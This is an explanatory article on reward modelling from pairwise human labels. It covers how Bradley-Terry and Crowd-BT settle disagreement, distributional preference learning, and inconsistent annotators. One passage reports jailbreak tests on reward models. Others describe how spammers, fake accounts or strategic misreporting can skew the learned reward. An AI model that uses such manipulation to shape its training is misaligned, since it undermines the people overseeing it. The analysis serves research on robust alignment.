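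The result requires unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for each item. A finite solution must also exist, which a penalty on large scores guarantees. Without the penalty, the result holds because the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each score is zero at the best fit. Each item's average predicted chance of winning therefore equals its observed share of wins. The predicted average rises with the item's score, so a higher share of wins always means a higher score.

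This can put an item first even when most people prefer another. Let 60 people rank A above B above C, while 40 rank B above C above A:

| Item | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score, with A at 0 | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | −1.24 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first because nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. They also point out that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting instead ranks items by the number of majority contests they win, which puts A first.

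Crowd-BT also ends up ranking A above the compromise. If everyone labels all three pairs, the first reliability update leaves the 60 annotators in the majority at 1 and lowers the 40 in the minority to about 0.67. The minority's labels then carry less weight, so the next round ranks A first. A developer who adds reliability parameters to remove noise may therefore also change how the reward model settles disagreements.

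None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 20. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, yet 80% of labels are against it.

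Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking of items by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. Bradley-Terry does recover it when hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation, centred on zero, to every item. This assumption is plausible when annotators perceive items carelessly, but not in the Pell Grant case, where the variation is specific to one topic.

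The Borda result applies only loosely to a real reward model, because the model is trained on few labels and its network can't score every reply freely. The ranking also depends on which replies the developer includes. In the example above, replacing A with four nearly identical versions would put all four ahead of B, because B would then be compared with more replies that beat it. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models readily produce such near-duplicates.

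### A distribution of rewards for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), represents its effects by giving each item a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each item, and the probability of preferring A is

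P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values. It finds the chance that a reward drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, counting ties as half. Both versions train on ordinary pairwise labels by maximum likelihood, and neither needs annotator identifiers.

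We can't estimate the spread from a single query, because a 60–40 split fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The model has to learn from other comparisons which kinds of item produce unpredictable results.

To test DPL, the researchers used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They hid from the model which standard each annotator had followed, and measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the text explains. In the version of DPL that outputs a mean and standard deviation, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value showed that information affecting the annotators' preferences was missing.

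They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one, and how often it agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. All the models were trained on the combined data.

| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
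| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with evenly spaced values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, since DPL without it did worse than the ordinary model. The rule gives great weight to people who object to a reply. That is sensible when the objection concerns harm, but it would also let a small group veto a reply over matters of taste.

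Distributional preference learning (DPL) can't show why people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random human error as hidden context too, so a wide distribution of scores may reflect opposing values or careless clicking. Chhan and colleagues object that DPL doesn't use annotator identifiers, which could help to distinguish the two.

### When the dissenters really are wrong

The shared-reward assumption is correct for some tasks. For example, which of two countries has more people does not depend on the annotator's values, so an annotator who picks the less populous one is mistaken. Spammers express no view of the items.

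Treating every dissent as a sincere opinion would let annotators who click at random influence the learned reward. If 20 people prefer A and 80 spammers click at random, the expected split is 60–40 in favor of A. A developer who took this for a difference of opinion would try to accommodate a 40% minority that doesn't exist. Anyone able to run many accounts could fake such a minority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence the learned model also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the three-item example, the 60 people who like A best could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda count would then fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and A would win with 0.60.

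### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both sides of this debate assume too much, because some annotators have no stable preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- a non-attitude, given only because the task demands an answer
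- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot and which depends on wording or context
- a measurement artefact, such as a rating from someone who misunderstood the task
- a genuine preference

One annotator in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

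The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had rated identical replies at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The researchers also judged from a prompt's content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of greetings were always non-attitudes follows largely from their definition.

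Both datasets use scores from 0 to 100, so some of the inconsistency may come from people using the scale differently from day to day, a problem that matters less for comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, but they expect more trouble with questions of value.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They take this as evidence that the inconsistency isn't random noise. But someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the measure may favour severe raters. Filtering by consistency could then remove permissive opinions along with the noise. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

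### Which evidence can tell them apart?

The same 60–40 split can arise in at least five ways. For each, the table shows the results a developer would expect from asking everyone the query again and from testing everyone on gold pairs, assuming that people forget their first answer and that anyone who reads a gold pair can see the right answer.

| Source of the split | People who repeat their answer | Correct answers on gold pairs |
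|---|---|---|
| 60 firmly prefer A, 40 firmly prefer B | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 52% | 100% |
| 20 firmly prefer A, 80 have no preference | 60% | 100% |
| 20 firmly prefer A, 80 are spammers | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers A, but 40 misread the instructions and choose the worse item | 100% | 60% |

Gold pairs can show that someone isn't paying attention or has misunderstood the task. They can't settle a contested query, because a query with no agreed answer can't serve as a gold pair. Passing the test also doesn't show that a person has an opinion about anything else. If gold pairs are chosen by consensus, the test can also mark sincere minority views as wrong. For example, if 5% of people sincerely hold the minority view on a query, 11 labels will still reach a 90% agreement threshold about nine times in ten.

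**Repeated questions** can separate firm opinions from guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking again later, rewording the query, swapping the order of the replies, and asking about related items. Each repeat uses up a label, but they argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. Stable answers don't prove a sincere preference, because someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions also gives stable answers, as does someone who always clicks left if the replies stay in the same order. Unstable answers don't prove carelessness, since they can also come from real but weak preferences, which everyone has in the second row of the table. With one repeat from each of 100 people, the standard error is about five percentage points, too large to distinguish this case reliably from the third row.

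Comparing dissenters' labels can provide evidence of a shared opinion, which one person's labels cannot. If two annotators each dissent on a random 40% of queries, they will dissent together on about 16%. Two people who share a minority opinion will dissent together far more often. Chhan and colleagues used this pattern to separate a simulated minority from the majority, but it worked only when the queries set the two groups' goals against each other. A shared misreading or a coordinated attack would produce the same pattern as a shared opinion.

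Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish two groups whose labels look alike. One annotator may choose B because it warns about a side effect, while another may have thought the task was to choose the longer reply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews to find out how people interpret words such as "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Consistency checks can't detect this difference, because both annotators may apply their own meaning reliably. But a stated reason doesn't establish that the annotator held the preference before being asked. Someone who forms a preference on the spot can form a reason for it just as quickly, and someone who wants to manipulate the reward can invent one.
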